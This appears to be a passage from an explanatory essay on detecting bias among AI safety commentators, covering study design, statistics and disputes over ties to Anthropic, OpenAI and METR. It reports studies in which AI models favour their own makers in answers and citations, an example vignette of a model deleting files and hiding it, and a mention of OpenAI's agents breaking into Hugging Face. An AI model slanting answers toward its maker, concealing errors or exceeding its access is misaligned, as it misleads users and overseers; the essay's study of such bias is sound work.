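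This calculation is valid only if both groups would have changed equally without the previews. That isn't the case if the developer chose writers who were already becoming more favorable to it, though the researcher can look for signs of that in their earlier work. Previews also lead to launch-day reviews, which may be milder than investigations regardless of who writes them, so she should compare reviews only with other reviews.

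People can also learn from access. In the study of investor conferences by Markov, Subasi and two colleagues, analysts' recommendation changes moved share prices more when their firm had hosted a conference with the company. Investors apparently thought these analysts were better informed. If Pell became milder because she had seen good evidence, the 5 points would reflect learning rather than bias.

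Xu (2024), in *News Bias in Financial Journalists’ Social Networks*, tried to separate favouritism from knowledge by comparing articles about the same merger in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*. Journalists with a working relationship with the buyer, which Xu inferred from repeated exclusive stories, used about 37% fewer negative words than unconnected journalists. Those who had attended the same college as the buyer's chief executive used 20% fewer. The buyer's shares did better on the day a connected journalist's article appeared, but the advantage disappeared after about 40 trading days, which suggests that the more favourable articles contained no information of lasting value to investors. There is no share price for AI safety, but a researcher could check later whether reassuring claims by writers with ties to AI companies had proved correct.

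Shared taste can also look like favouritism. DellaVigna and Hermle (2017), in *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, found that News Corp outlets rated films from 20th Century Fox, a studio in the same group, higher than other studios' films. The outlets' critics might just have liked the kind of film Fox made, so DellaVigna and Hermle used people's ratings of individual films to separate taste from bias. They then found no evidence of bias.

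For AI, licensing deals provide some useful dates. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists OpenAI's deal with News Corp on 22 May 2024, worth more than $250 million over five years, and its deal that month with the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, worth at least $16 million a year. Axios's *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) describes several grants to local newsrooms and a 2025 deal in which OpenAI funded Axios's own expansion into cities such as Pittsburgh and Huntsville.

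A researcher could compare how coverage of OpenAI changed after each deal at these outlets and at outlets that had no deal. Publishers that have sued OpenAI would be a poor comparison, since they have their own conflict of interest. Most licensing money goes to the publisher, so a reporter may hardly notice it. Le Monde would be a stronger test, because it shares 25% of its AI licensing revenue with its journalists.

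### How much writing a study needs

An effect of 6 points is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose the researcher wants an 80% probability of detecting it with the usual 5% significance test. If *p* is the share of critical items in each of the four cells (two groups, before and after), each cell needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of *p*(1 − *p*)) / effect² = 7.84 × 0.92 / 0.06² ≈ 2,000 items

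The 1.96 comes from the significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% probability. Isolating the 5 points specific to the developer takes many more items, because the items about rivals add four cells and their own random variation. Each of the eight cells would need nearly 6,000 items, for a total of about 47,000.

A weekly newsletter produces about 50 items a year, so 2,000 items per group would require 40 writers, if every item is about the developer. But items by one writer aren't independent, since the writer's bad mood one year would affect all of them. To allow for this, the researcher must multiply the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of items per writer in each period and *r* is the correlation between those items after allowing for the writer's usual tone. With 50 items per writer and a correlation of only 0.02, each group needs 80 writers instead of 40.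 Twenty writers per group would never be enough, however much they wrote, because at that correlation their items can't provide more information than 1,000 independent ones.

There may not be 80 AI safety writers who gained early access on known dates. Academics are easier to find in large numbers. Bosten and Kleinberg suggested comparing researchers before and after they join companies, but that would measure the effect of a job, which is probably larger than the effect of early access. For newsletters, it would help to use a finer measure than "critical or not" and to compare articles about the same event, as Xu did.

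Hidden ties make the effect harder to detect. If a fifth of the comparison writers secretly gained access at the same time, a true effect of 6 points would look like 4.8, and the study would need more than 1.5 times as many items. Public records missed most of the company funding that Bak-Coleman and colleagues found on editors' CVs, so a study of commentators should also ask them about their ties in confidence.

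### When access ends

If previews made Pell milder, she should become harsher after they stop. But companies often drop people for being harsh, as Westphal and Deephouse found with chief executives and journalists. A researcher therefore needs cases where access ended for an unrelated reason, such as a developer closing its preview programme to everyone or a funder leaving the field.

Xu used journalists' job changes to test whether ties cause favourable coverage. If a company's only friendly reporter leaves the *Wall Street Journal* just before the company announces a merger, that reporter almost certainly won't cover the deal for the paper, for reasons unrelated to the deal. The favouritism remained when Xu used the timing of such moves to predict which companies would be covered by a friendly reporter. The departure of an AI developer's press officer who had been close to particular writers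 might allow a similar test.

Job changes can also distort a study. Xu found that connected journalists were 11% more likely than others to leave for work outside journalism. If the friendliest writers take jobs at developers and drop out of the sample, the remaining group will look harsher on average even if no one has become more critical.

A much larger loss of access happened at the Pentagon on 15 October 2025. Dozens of reporters handed in their badges rather than accept new restrictions on their work, which nearly all news outlets rejected (Bauder, 2025, *Journalists turn in access badges, exit Pentagon*). The walkout is attractive for research because the reporters all lost access on the same day, whatever each had written. Nobody seems to have published a study of it yet.

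A study of the Pentagon walkout would need to follow individual reporters rather than the press corps as a whole, because the membership of the press corps changed. The German broadcaster DW says that only 26 accredited journalists remained after the walkout, and that 60 more joined in November, mostly from pro-Trump outlets. Coverage by accredited journalists may therefore have changed completely without any reporter changing their mind. The reporters who left could be compared with colleagues who cover other departments, but the ones who left had also just quarrelled with the Pentagon and lost some of their sources. If they became more critical, it might be because they were angry or less well informed, rather than because they no longer felt pressure to write favourably.

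### The same incident under another name

A researcher can run an experiment instead of waiting for such events. She writes short accounts of safety incidents, called vignettes, and varies the developer's name at random. One commentator reads that OpenAI's model deleted a customer's files and hid the fact, while another reads the same about Google's. Each rates how serious the incident was. Because the names were assigned at random, a consistent difference in the ratings must come from the name.

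In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran tests like this on AI models instead of people. In one, a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was another developer. OpenAI's models showed no such difference, and Google's Gemini gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google.

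A company's name can also be relevant information, because one company may have earned more trust than another. Betley and colleagues avoided this problem by asking a question whose answer shouldn't depend on which company was named. They showed the models a post that criticized language models and tagged one AI company, then asked whether any company would reach human-level AI with such models. Two Claude models still gave more optimistic answers when the post tagged Anthropic. Researchers could similarly ask commentators how serious a fully described failure was, rather than whether the company could be trusted to fix it.

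Ratings alone could miss some of the bias. In another test, a user with a job offer asked for research on how much interesting work matters. When the duller job on offer was at Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper about how people can reshape their jobs, compared with 15% when the user was considering leaving Anthropic. People may also be selective without noticing it, so the researcher should ask commentators for a paragraph as well as a rating, and tally which facts they mention.

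If Pell treats the developer that gives her previews more gently in such an experiment, the previews may not be the cause, since she may have admired the company before it invited her. Testing her before and after she gains access, and testing similar writers without previews, would help show whether they are. The experiment could also miss a real bias, because commentators who guess its purpose will take more care to appear impartial, and those with the most to hide may decline to take part.

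### What a commentator leaves out

Beattie, Durante and colleagues used official car recalls as an independent list of events that newspapers might have ignored. AI has no equally authoritative list, but for *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) assembled 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to test how AI models discuss their makers.

They searched the *New York Times* and popular links on the technology forum Hacker News, used an AI model to score how damaging each story was, and removed duplicates. Four experts in AI policy and journalism suggested stories that the search had missed. An audit of safety commentary would need a narrower list, because theirs includes stories like one about a customer who waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem. The audit would also need other sources, since the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 and may have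 its own reasons to pursue some stories.

One writer's choices rarely give a clear answer. Suppose, as before, that Pell covered four of ten incidents at her developer and nine of ten similar ones elsewhere. If she had picked her 13 incidents at random from the 20, a gap at least that large would appear about 6% of the time. With many writers, the researcher could test whether those who gain access start to skip more of their developer's incidents than the comparison writers do. The researcher would also have to ask about contracts, because a writer who learned of an incident under a confidentiality agreement may not be allowed to mention it.

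### Scored forecasts

Criticism can fall because a company deserves less of it, but forecasts can be checked against what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the probability a forecaster gave, *p*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose Pell gives a 10% chance to each of 20 events that would embarrass her developer, such as an outside tester finding a serious flaw in its next model. If six happen, her score is (6 × 0.81 + 14 × 0.01) / 20 = 0.25. She would have scored 0.21 if she had said 30% each time.

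The score alone doesn't show whether Pell's forecasts were too low or too high. A pessimistic writer who said 50% every time would also score 0.25. The researcher must therefore compare the average forecast with how often the events happened. Pell's average was 20 points too low, and the pessimistic writer's was 20 points too high. If Pell's forecasts about rival developers were right on average, her error would be specific to the company that gives her previews.

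The forecasters' error could still be bad luck. If 10% had been the right probability for every event, and the events were independent, six or more would happen only about 1% of the time. But one badly flawed model could cause several of the events at once, so the chance could be higher than that. Forecasters without ties should answer the same questions, because if their forecasts were also 20 points too low, the year was probably just surprising.

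The researcher should choose the questions, because Pell could otherwise pick easy ones. Financial analysts routinely publish earnings forecasts, which Chen and Matsumoto used to compare the accuracy of favoured and unfavoured analysts. But AI commentators seldom give probabilities for events in the next few months, and a forecast of human extinction can't be usefully scored. Pell could also forecast honestly in a survey and still write gentle reviews, so the method would work best alongside a study of her published work.

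### Ratings without names

Blind rating can provide the baseline that the other studies mostly lack. The researcher takes a developer's safety report, replaces the company's name with "Company A", and asks experts without ties to rate how serious its problems are. She compares their ratings with the verdicts of commentators who knew whose report it was. If commentators who received previews from a developer were more lenient than the blind experts about that developer, but not about its rivals, they probably departed from the evidence in the report. They might have had a good reason, though, if the developer had shown them evidence that it left out of the report.

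Experts may also recognize the company from its products or prose. The researcher can ask them to guess which company it is, and if most guess correctly, the rating wasn't blind.

Hiding names may work better than asking people to ignore them. Betley and colleagues gave AI coding agents sets of four answers to grade. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models at random, so a grader who ignored the labels would have picked each one about 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent picked answers attributed to Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and answers attributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 26%. On everyday questions, a general request for fairness removed the effect of the labels for Anthropic's agent but not for OpenAI's. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers, and not the labels, removed it for both.

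### Deciding the rules first

A researcher who looked at 3, 6 and 12 months after the first preview, then reported only the period with the largest drop in criticism, could find an effect where there was none. She can prevent this by preregistering the study, which means publishing her plan before she collects the results. The plan should specify the writers, the dates, the test, what counts as criticism and which claims would serve the developer.

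Finke and Casper preregistered their study. Testing seven companies separately at the 5% level gives about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, so they used a correction that makes each test stricter. Their plan contained mistakes. For example, two of the scoring guides were reversed, and the text contradicted itself about which statistical test to use. They fixed the mistakes and listed the changes, so readers can judge whether the changes favoured the result.

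Coders also have to classify items consistently. If two coders each mark 40% of items as critical, they would agree on 52% of all items by chance, so an agreement rate of 80% overstates their consistency. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Random coding mistakes make real effects harder to detect. If the coders catch 85% of critical items and wrongly mark 15% of the others as critical, a true difference of 6 points shrinks to 4.2, and the study needs about twice as many items to detect it. Mistakes that favour one company are worse, because they can make an effect appear where none exists.

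### AI models as coders

Most researchers couldn't pay people to read 47,000 items, so they would probably use AI models. But the companies that make the best-known models are often the ones the commentators write about.

Finke and Casper tested whether models favour their makers, both when discussing bad news and when grading other models' answers about it. On their scale, a score of +1 would mean that a company's models were entirely favourable about that company and entirely unfavourable about the others.

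| Company | When its models discuss the news | When its models grade answers |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.003 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.007 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | −0.005 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.001 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | +0.016 |
| Meta | −0.003 | +0.004 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.004 |

The first four companies' models clearly favoured their makers when they discussed the news, but no company's models clearly did so as graders. This is encouraging, because coding newsletters is more like grading, and the graders knew which company each story was about. But they had detailed scoring guides, and the data don't rule out a lean large enough to matter. For OpenAI's graders, the lean could be as large as 0.017, or nearly 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the effect in the newsletter example was only 5 or 6 points. Newer models may also behave differently.

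Using models from several companies to code criticism would help only if the models made different mistakes. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses an earlier experiment in which five models chose between texts written by people and by AI. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models had no detectable preference for their own text over other models' text. The author discloses that the question bears on his company's business, which is selling measurements of how AI systems describe brands. Models' preferences in product descriptions may not affect how they code criticism, but the result shows that models from different companies can agree with one another and disagree with people.

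A researcher should therefore compare several models with human coders who can't see the names, and check the errors for each developer separately. Suppose the humans mark 40% of items about Anthropic and 40% of items about OpenAI as critical, while Claude marks 36% of the Anthropic items and 40% of the OpenAI items. In a simple comparison of how a writer treats the two companies, Claude's 4-point undercount for Anthropic would look like bias by the writer. In the before-and-after study, the undercount would cancel out if it was the same for both groups in both years. It might change if the researcher switched to a new version of Claude halfway through, so she should code everything with one version, in random order and with the dates removed.

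If Claude and the human coders disagree on a fifth of the items, this check needs nearly 2,000 human-coded items about each company to reliably detect a 4-point lean. Swapping the company names takes less work. The researcher gives Claude each passage twice, once with Anthropic's name and once with OpenAI's, and counts how often its verdict changes. If Claude is more lenient toward Anthropic in 5% of the pairs and harsher in 1%, about 300 passages would be enough to detect the lean. She would still need some human coding to find mistakes that all the models share.

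### Checking one commentator

A reader can try small versions of these methods on a single commentator. A subscriber to Pell's newsletter could find out when the previews began and write down which claims would help the developer. She could then read every issue from the year before and the year after, not just the ones she remembers, and count the criticisms of the developer and of its rivals. She could also compare Pell's coverage with someone else's list of incidents. Finally, she could replace the developer's name with a rival's in a favorable passage and see whether the verdict still seems reasonable, though the result would depend on how fair she is herself.

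Suppose criticism of the developer falls from 20 of 50 items to 15 of 50, the same 10-point drop as in the first table. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 29 points to a rise of about 9, so the drop could easily be chance. Even a much clearer change would be hard to attribute to the previews, because Pell may have hired an editor or changed her mind about AI in the month they began. Such coincidences tend to average out in a large study, but this comparison covers only Pell, and nobody can see what she would have written without the previews.

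The subscriber also couldn't simply apply the result of a large study to Pell. An average fall of 6 points could mean that every writer with access became slightly milder, or that one in five became 30 points milder and the rest didn't change. In the second case, Pell could be in either group.

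## What goes wrong when people are accused of bias without evidence?

Someone can call Joan Pell captured in a minute, but a reader could spend weeks checking whether early access had changed her newsletter and still not know. In 2025 and 2026, people made accusations like this against both those who warn about AI and those who reassure the public. Many accusers could point to a real tie, but few showed that it had changed anyone's judgement.

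### When interests matter

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from, such as saying that a figure must be wrong because OpenAI published it. The circumstantial ad hominem is the similar mistake of dismissing an argument because the person making it has something to gain, even though people with a motive to say something are sometimes right.

A person's interests can still be relevant. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) note in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* that attacks on someone's character are fallacious when character has no bearing on the issue, but that a scientist's conflict of interest may well bear on her findings.

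A commentator's ties to an AI developer matter mostly when readers have to take her word for something. Suppose Pell, who gets previews from a developer, writes that its new model refused all 50 dangerous requests she tried in a private demonstration. Readers can't check this, so they should care that the developer can cancel her previews. She also argues that a critical study exaggerated the model's danger by counting the same failures twice. Anyone can check the study for double counting, and the argument is equally good whoever makes it.

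Many arguments fall in between. Most readers can't check a statistical method, but an expert without ties could check it for them. A motive is also a good reason to look for what Pell left out.

Distrusting Pell doesn't justify believing the opposite of what she says. Suppose a reader thinks the model has a 70% chance of being safe, and that Pell would praise it 90% of the time whether it was safe or not. Her praise is then no evidence either way, so the estimate should stay at 70%.

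### Praise as proof, criticism as cover

If a critic takes Pell's praise of the developer as proof of capture and her criticism of it as an attempt to look independent, nothing she writes can change his mind.

This is also bad arithmetic. In the earlier example, praise raised the chance that Pell was captured from 20% to 27%, and withholding praise lowered it to about 6%. Since 66% of such writers would praise the model and 34% wouldn't, the average of the two results is the starting figure:

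0.66 × 27% + 0.34 × 6% ≈ 20%

If praise in a review is evidence that the commentator is captured, the absence of praise must be evidence against it, because a critic's estimate before reading should equal the average of the estimates he might reach afterwards, weighted by how likely each is. A critic who would raise his estimate either way is saying that it should have been higher before he read the review, and he needs other evidence for that.

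A captured writer might publish small complaints as cover, to look tough while keeping quiet about serious ones. In the simple model described earlier, though, a writer who only feared losing her previews would tend to drop the small complaints first. So the critic can test his theory if he says in advance which criticisms would count as serious.

### As damaging as fraud

Barnes and colleagues tested how much an allegation of a conflict of interest lowers belief in a scientist's claims. They recruited 439 American college students, then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states. Participants read short scientific claims on invented or obscure subjects, so that few would already have an opinion. In one, a Dr Martinez said a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers.

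Each person saw six claims alone and six followed by a sentence attacking the research, the researcher or both. They rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). This table shows how far each attack moved ratings toward opposition, compared with the same claim's average rating without an attack.

| What people read | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
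| The researcher faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The researcher faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The researcher had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The researcher's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Other researchers thought the researcher sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four attacks had a clear effect, and the differences between them could have been due to chance. The last two had no clear effect. Learning that Dr Martinez had been a paid consultant for the powder's maker therefore did about as much damage as learning that he had faked the data. Barnes and colleagues had expected attacks on the person alone to do less damage than attacks on the research.

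It was reasonable for people to react to the consultancy, because they couldn't check the claim themselves. It is harder to defend treating the consultancy as seriously as fabrication in the study they were judging. Pell's long-time subscribers might be harder to sway, because these people had read only a sentence about a stranger, who never got to reply.

Still, the result suggests a bad incentive. An expert can take several days to find a flaw in a developer's safety report, while finding an old consulting job may take one web search. If both persuade readers equally well, accusers have little reason to look for flaws in the report.

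### Sacks, Kwon and the subpoenas

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks was answering a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark and mainly blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Sacks has also spoken of a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

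Dario Amodei rejected the accusation and said he shared Vice President JD Vance's hopes for beneficial AI. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Sacks was telling a version of the bootlegger story, and part of it is easy to check. California had just passed SB 53, which requires certain developers of advanced models to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. One could find out how many start-ups the law covers and what it costs them. The charge of "fear-mongering" is harder to establish, because it suggests that Anthropic exaggerates the danger on purpose, and Sacks gives no evidence of that in the remarks Pietsch quotes. According to Platformer, a new frontier model later led Trump officials to reconsider their view that such fears were overblown. Knowing Anthropic's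 commercial motive hadn't shown them whether the danger was real.

OpenAI suspected that Elon Musk, who runs the competing company xAI, was secretly helping its critics. Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit business, and Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time staff, had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. Encode had also worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law. In August 2025, as Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, sat down to dinner with his wife, a sheriff's deputy brought him a subpoena for documents from OpenAI. On 10 October, after SB 53 had become law, Calvin publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation, as Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*.

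Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode hadn't fully disclosed its funding and that its support for Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". He called the subpoena a routine step and said OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53. Calvin said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff. He also pointed to a letter in which OpenAI urged California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international safety agreements.

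Kwon published the subpoena's nine requests, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, a post openly hostile to OpenAI. Several cover Encode's dealings with Musk, including any donations. Others cover the names of all Encode's funders, and all documents and communications about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI. Kwon said lawyers normally start with broad requests and negotiate them down.

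Tyler Johnston got a similar subpoena. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on AI companies. He said that neither he nor the group had taken part in Musk's case, and that OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee they had talked to about the restructuring. He said he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him. Kwon replied that the Midas Project, like Musk, had campaigned against the restructuring, and that this raised questions about its funders and about coordination.

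An AI safety group could have its own reasons to oppose the restructuring, so agreeing with Musk about it is weak evidence of taking his money. Asking about donations from Musk was a fair way to find out. The request about SB 53 went much further, and OpenAI made it while politicians were still debating the bill. This makes Calvin's suspicion of intimidation reasonable. But lawyers often ask for too much, and neither Calvin nor Johnston cites direct evidence of what OpenAI intended. Johnston's suggestion that OpenAI may have wanted to know "who they needed to buy off" is as speculative as the theory about Musk.

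Some of OpenAI's own staff were uneasy. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by speaking. He also thought Musk really was out to get the company.

### Was Coxon's resignation a "psyop"?

Three days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became public in September 2026, the *All-In* podcast released an episode called "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" A psyop (psychological operation) is a covert attempt to manipulate what people think. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Chamath Palihapitiya asked about "the game theory on the psyop" and Jason Calacanis wondered whether Coxon was a "rogue agent". Sacks, another host, said that the groups trying to shape public opinion ultimately wanted a federal department of AI.

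In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel says he first took the story more or less at face value, then followed up leads his son had found about Coxon's past. He concluded that Coxon had belonged to an organised group of people worried about AI before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the resignation was part of that group's media strategy. He thought Coxon's fears seemed sincere.

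In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thought Coxon had "stumbled into this new powder keg" with no idea what would follow. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before and attracted little attention. But by September, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and AI had made striking advances in mathematics, so many more people were ready to listen.

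If Goertzel is right about Coxon's past, the popular story of a programmer who suddenly noticed the danger of his own work is wrong. But that wouldn't show that anyone planned the publicity. Messages between Coxon and the group, or journalists who had heard about the resignation in advance, would be better evidence of planning. Widespread attention is weak evidence, because Lambert's explanation predicts it too.

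Coxon's warning could be true even if he planned his resignation. His earlier convictions are relevant to his testimony about his colleagues, but not to his argument that a race between companies is dangerous. In the version Goertzel repeats, Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares, so money seems an unlikely motive.

### METR and the "payroll"

METR became a target around the same time, after Amodei named it as an example of outside evaluators AI companies should let in. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. One of the main outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

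A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation finished. That is relevant, though a reader might also want to know when OpenAI first discussed the post with him. It was reasonable to raise the marriage, but the marriage doesn't show that the investigation reached the wrong conclusion.

Kevin Bass (2026) claimed on X that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". He argued that Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, and that their value had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Because the foundation funds organisations that have funded METR, he concluded that METR's funding depends on Anthropic's survival.

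Even if Bass's figures are all correct, they support only the concern that some people who have indirectly funded METR get richer when Anthropic does. Money from a shareholder's foundation isn't money from Anthropic, and METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers.

Bass also wrote that safety groups help Anthropic by hyping its models. On this theory, no report could count in METR's favour, because a reassuring one would protect Anthropic's share price and an alarming one would advertise its products.

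*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a better-documented case. METR had said that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praised METR's candour, then argued that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. A separate objection, which doesn't depend on social ties, is that METR has only about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands.

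METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspected it was tacitly understood that METR would get the money, and wrote "I can't prove" this, "but it probably was". Because Gyges made clear that this was a guess, readers can accept the grant as a fact and ignore the suspicion.

Gyges was less careful when he discussed Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. He said that suggesting METR for this role amounted to "a malicious lie" and that METR was complicit because it hadn't corrected Amodei. The ties and staff numbers support the view that METR is no substitute for a regulator, but to show that Amodei lied, Gyges would need evidence that Amodei knew the comparison was false.

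### Ten thousand tweets

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) investigated attacks on people who warn about AI. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts pushing the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticizing METR. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation.

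Johnston concluded that much of the backlash came from an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political groups working for them. He named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, *All-In* and the advocacy group Leading the Future, among others. But he also found many posts by people with no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams. A few came from critics on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype.

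He had a stake in the dispute, since his group campaigns on AI companies and OpenAI had subpoenaed him the year before. He accepted that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. He wrote that the charge of running a paid-for campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

His tweets show what these accounts posted and when. They are weaker evidence of coordination, because people who already disliked AI safety groups would all have reacted to the same news in the same week. He also started with accounts that were making the attacks. If 60% of them had industry ties, that would be striking if the figure were only 20% among people who regularly tweet about AI, but not if it were also 60%. It would help to compare the attacking accounts with accounts that posted about Coxon without attacking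 anyone.

One of Johnston's nine lines of attack was the argument that existing liability laws can substitute for new regulation. This is an ordinary policy position that someone could hold without questioning anybody's motives. Counting it alongside "doomer cult" makes the campaign of personal attacks look larger than it was.

### Accusations against the other side

Critics of the AI industry also infer too much from suspicious patterns. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (January 2026), Johnston asked whether someone was paying conservative influencers to oppose a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China, after more than a dozen of them had published suspiciously similar posts. He said the posts hinted at a coordinated effort, which seems fair, but the influencers could also have copied one another or worked from the same talking points without being paid. Contracts or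 bank records would be much better evidence of payment.

In December, Joe Bak-Coleman, who had already mapped the evaluators' ties, found several gaps in the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluations (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, 2026). For example, the check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He illustrated the problem with an invented evaluator who gets a lucrative offer from a company during an evaluation and writes a favourable report.

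These are useful criticisms of the rules. But Bak-Coleman also called the evaluations "clearly captured", and a loophole in the rules doesn't show that any evaluator has used it.

Mikhail Samin argued in an essay that Anthropic was untrustworthy, partly because it had broken its own commitments. The dispute that followed was about how to make such a case. When Samin asked a critic which passages were unfair, the critic replied that the whole essay seemed designed to attack the company. He said it was very hard to tell Samin's evidence from his inferences, or to see which standards he was holding Anthropic to. He also thought the word "untrustworthy" reduced a question of degree to a yes or no.

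Others defended the essay. One replied that a valid description of a complicated system can be simple, and that "untrustworthy" is sometimes the right one. Another said the essay's best feature was its grounding in fact, since Anthropic had made explicit statements and then violated them. That commenter disliked how the discussion had moved on to the psychology of Samin, the critic and Anthropic's staff.

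The critic's request was reasonable, because readers can't correct an inference if they mistake it for a fact. But his reply was hard to act on because he didn't name a passage. He also guessed that Samin was missing some important norms about healthy criticism, which is a claim about Samin rather than Anthropic. The exchange would have been more useful if they had taken one alleged broken promise at a time, quoted what the company had said, and asked whether its later conduct was consistent with it.

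### What false charges cost

Accusations might frighten people into silence. Calvin called the subpoena episode the most stressful period of his professional life, and an Encode colleague said it was "terrifying" to have such a rich company come after them. At least seven nonprofits have said they received subpoenas, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston says insurers refused to cover the Midas Project because of the news coverage.

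This is good evidence of stress and possibly of financial harm, but both came from legal demands, which are more frightening than a hostile tweet. Calvin and Johnston also kept speaking out. Calvin waited until SB 53 had become law before telling the full story, but he said he wanted people to discuss the bill instead of his quarrel with OpenAI. Anyone who did stop criticizing the company would be much harder to find.

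Research on scientists gives mixed evidence on how much accusations harm reputations. Greitemeyer and Sagioglou (2015), in *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher’s Credibility?*, asked 185 people to rate a researcher on a scale from −5 to +5. People who had heard that his university's ethics committee wanted one of his papers retracted rated him about −0.2 on average, compared with +1.5 among people who hadn't. Some of the first group then learned that he had been wrongly accused, and their average rose to about +1.9. In a second experiment, clearing the researcher also restored his credibility.

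This is encouraging, but commentators rarely have an ethics committee that can clear them. If someone calls Pell captured, nobody has the authority to rule that she isn't, and people who saw the accusation may never see her reply.

*Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* found no clear drop in how often other researchers cited scientists accused of scientific misconduct. The estimates pointed to a drop but were too uncertain to rule out chance. Other scientists can also read an accused colleague's papers and judge the work for themselves, but Pell's readers often can't do this with her private tests.

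Some accusations spread suspicion through chains of association. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) points out that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the US government. Neither fact bears on whether METR tested a model properly.

Influence can fail to pass at any link in a chain of funding, so a long chain is weaker evidence of influence than it may look on a diagram. Suppose an investor funds a charity, the charity funds an institute, and the institute pays a writer. If each link has an independent 50% chance of passing on the investor's wishes, those wishes reach the writer only 12.5% of the time.

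False accusations could also make people less willing to disclose their ties. Suppose Pell would lose 20 points of trust, on an invented scale, by disclosing a friendship with a developer's employee, and 100 if she were caught hiding it. If she cares only about her reputation, she will disclose the friendship when she thinks the chance of being caught is above 20%. If accusers start treating every disclosed friendship as proof of capture, she might lose 50 points by disclosing hers, and she will keep quiet unless she thinks the chance is above 50%.

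There is some evidence that disclosing ties hurts the people who disclose them. *Values in environmental research* cites studies in which people thought less of research when scientists disclosed industry funding, though some scholars think scientists who are open about their values may gain respect. Gyges used METR's own statement about its staff's friendships against it. Even so, METR did publish the statement, and Casey Newton still tells readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Nobody seems to have measured whether accusations have made other AI commentators more secretive.

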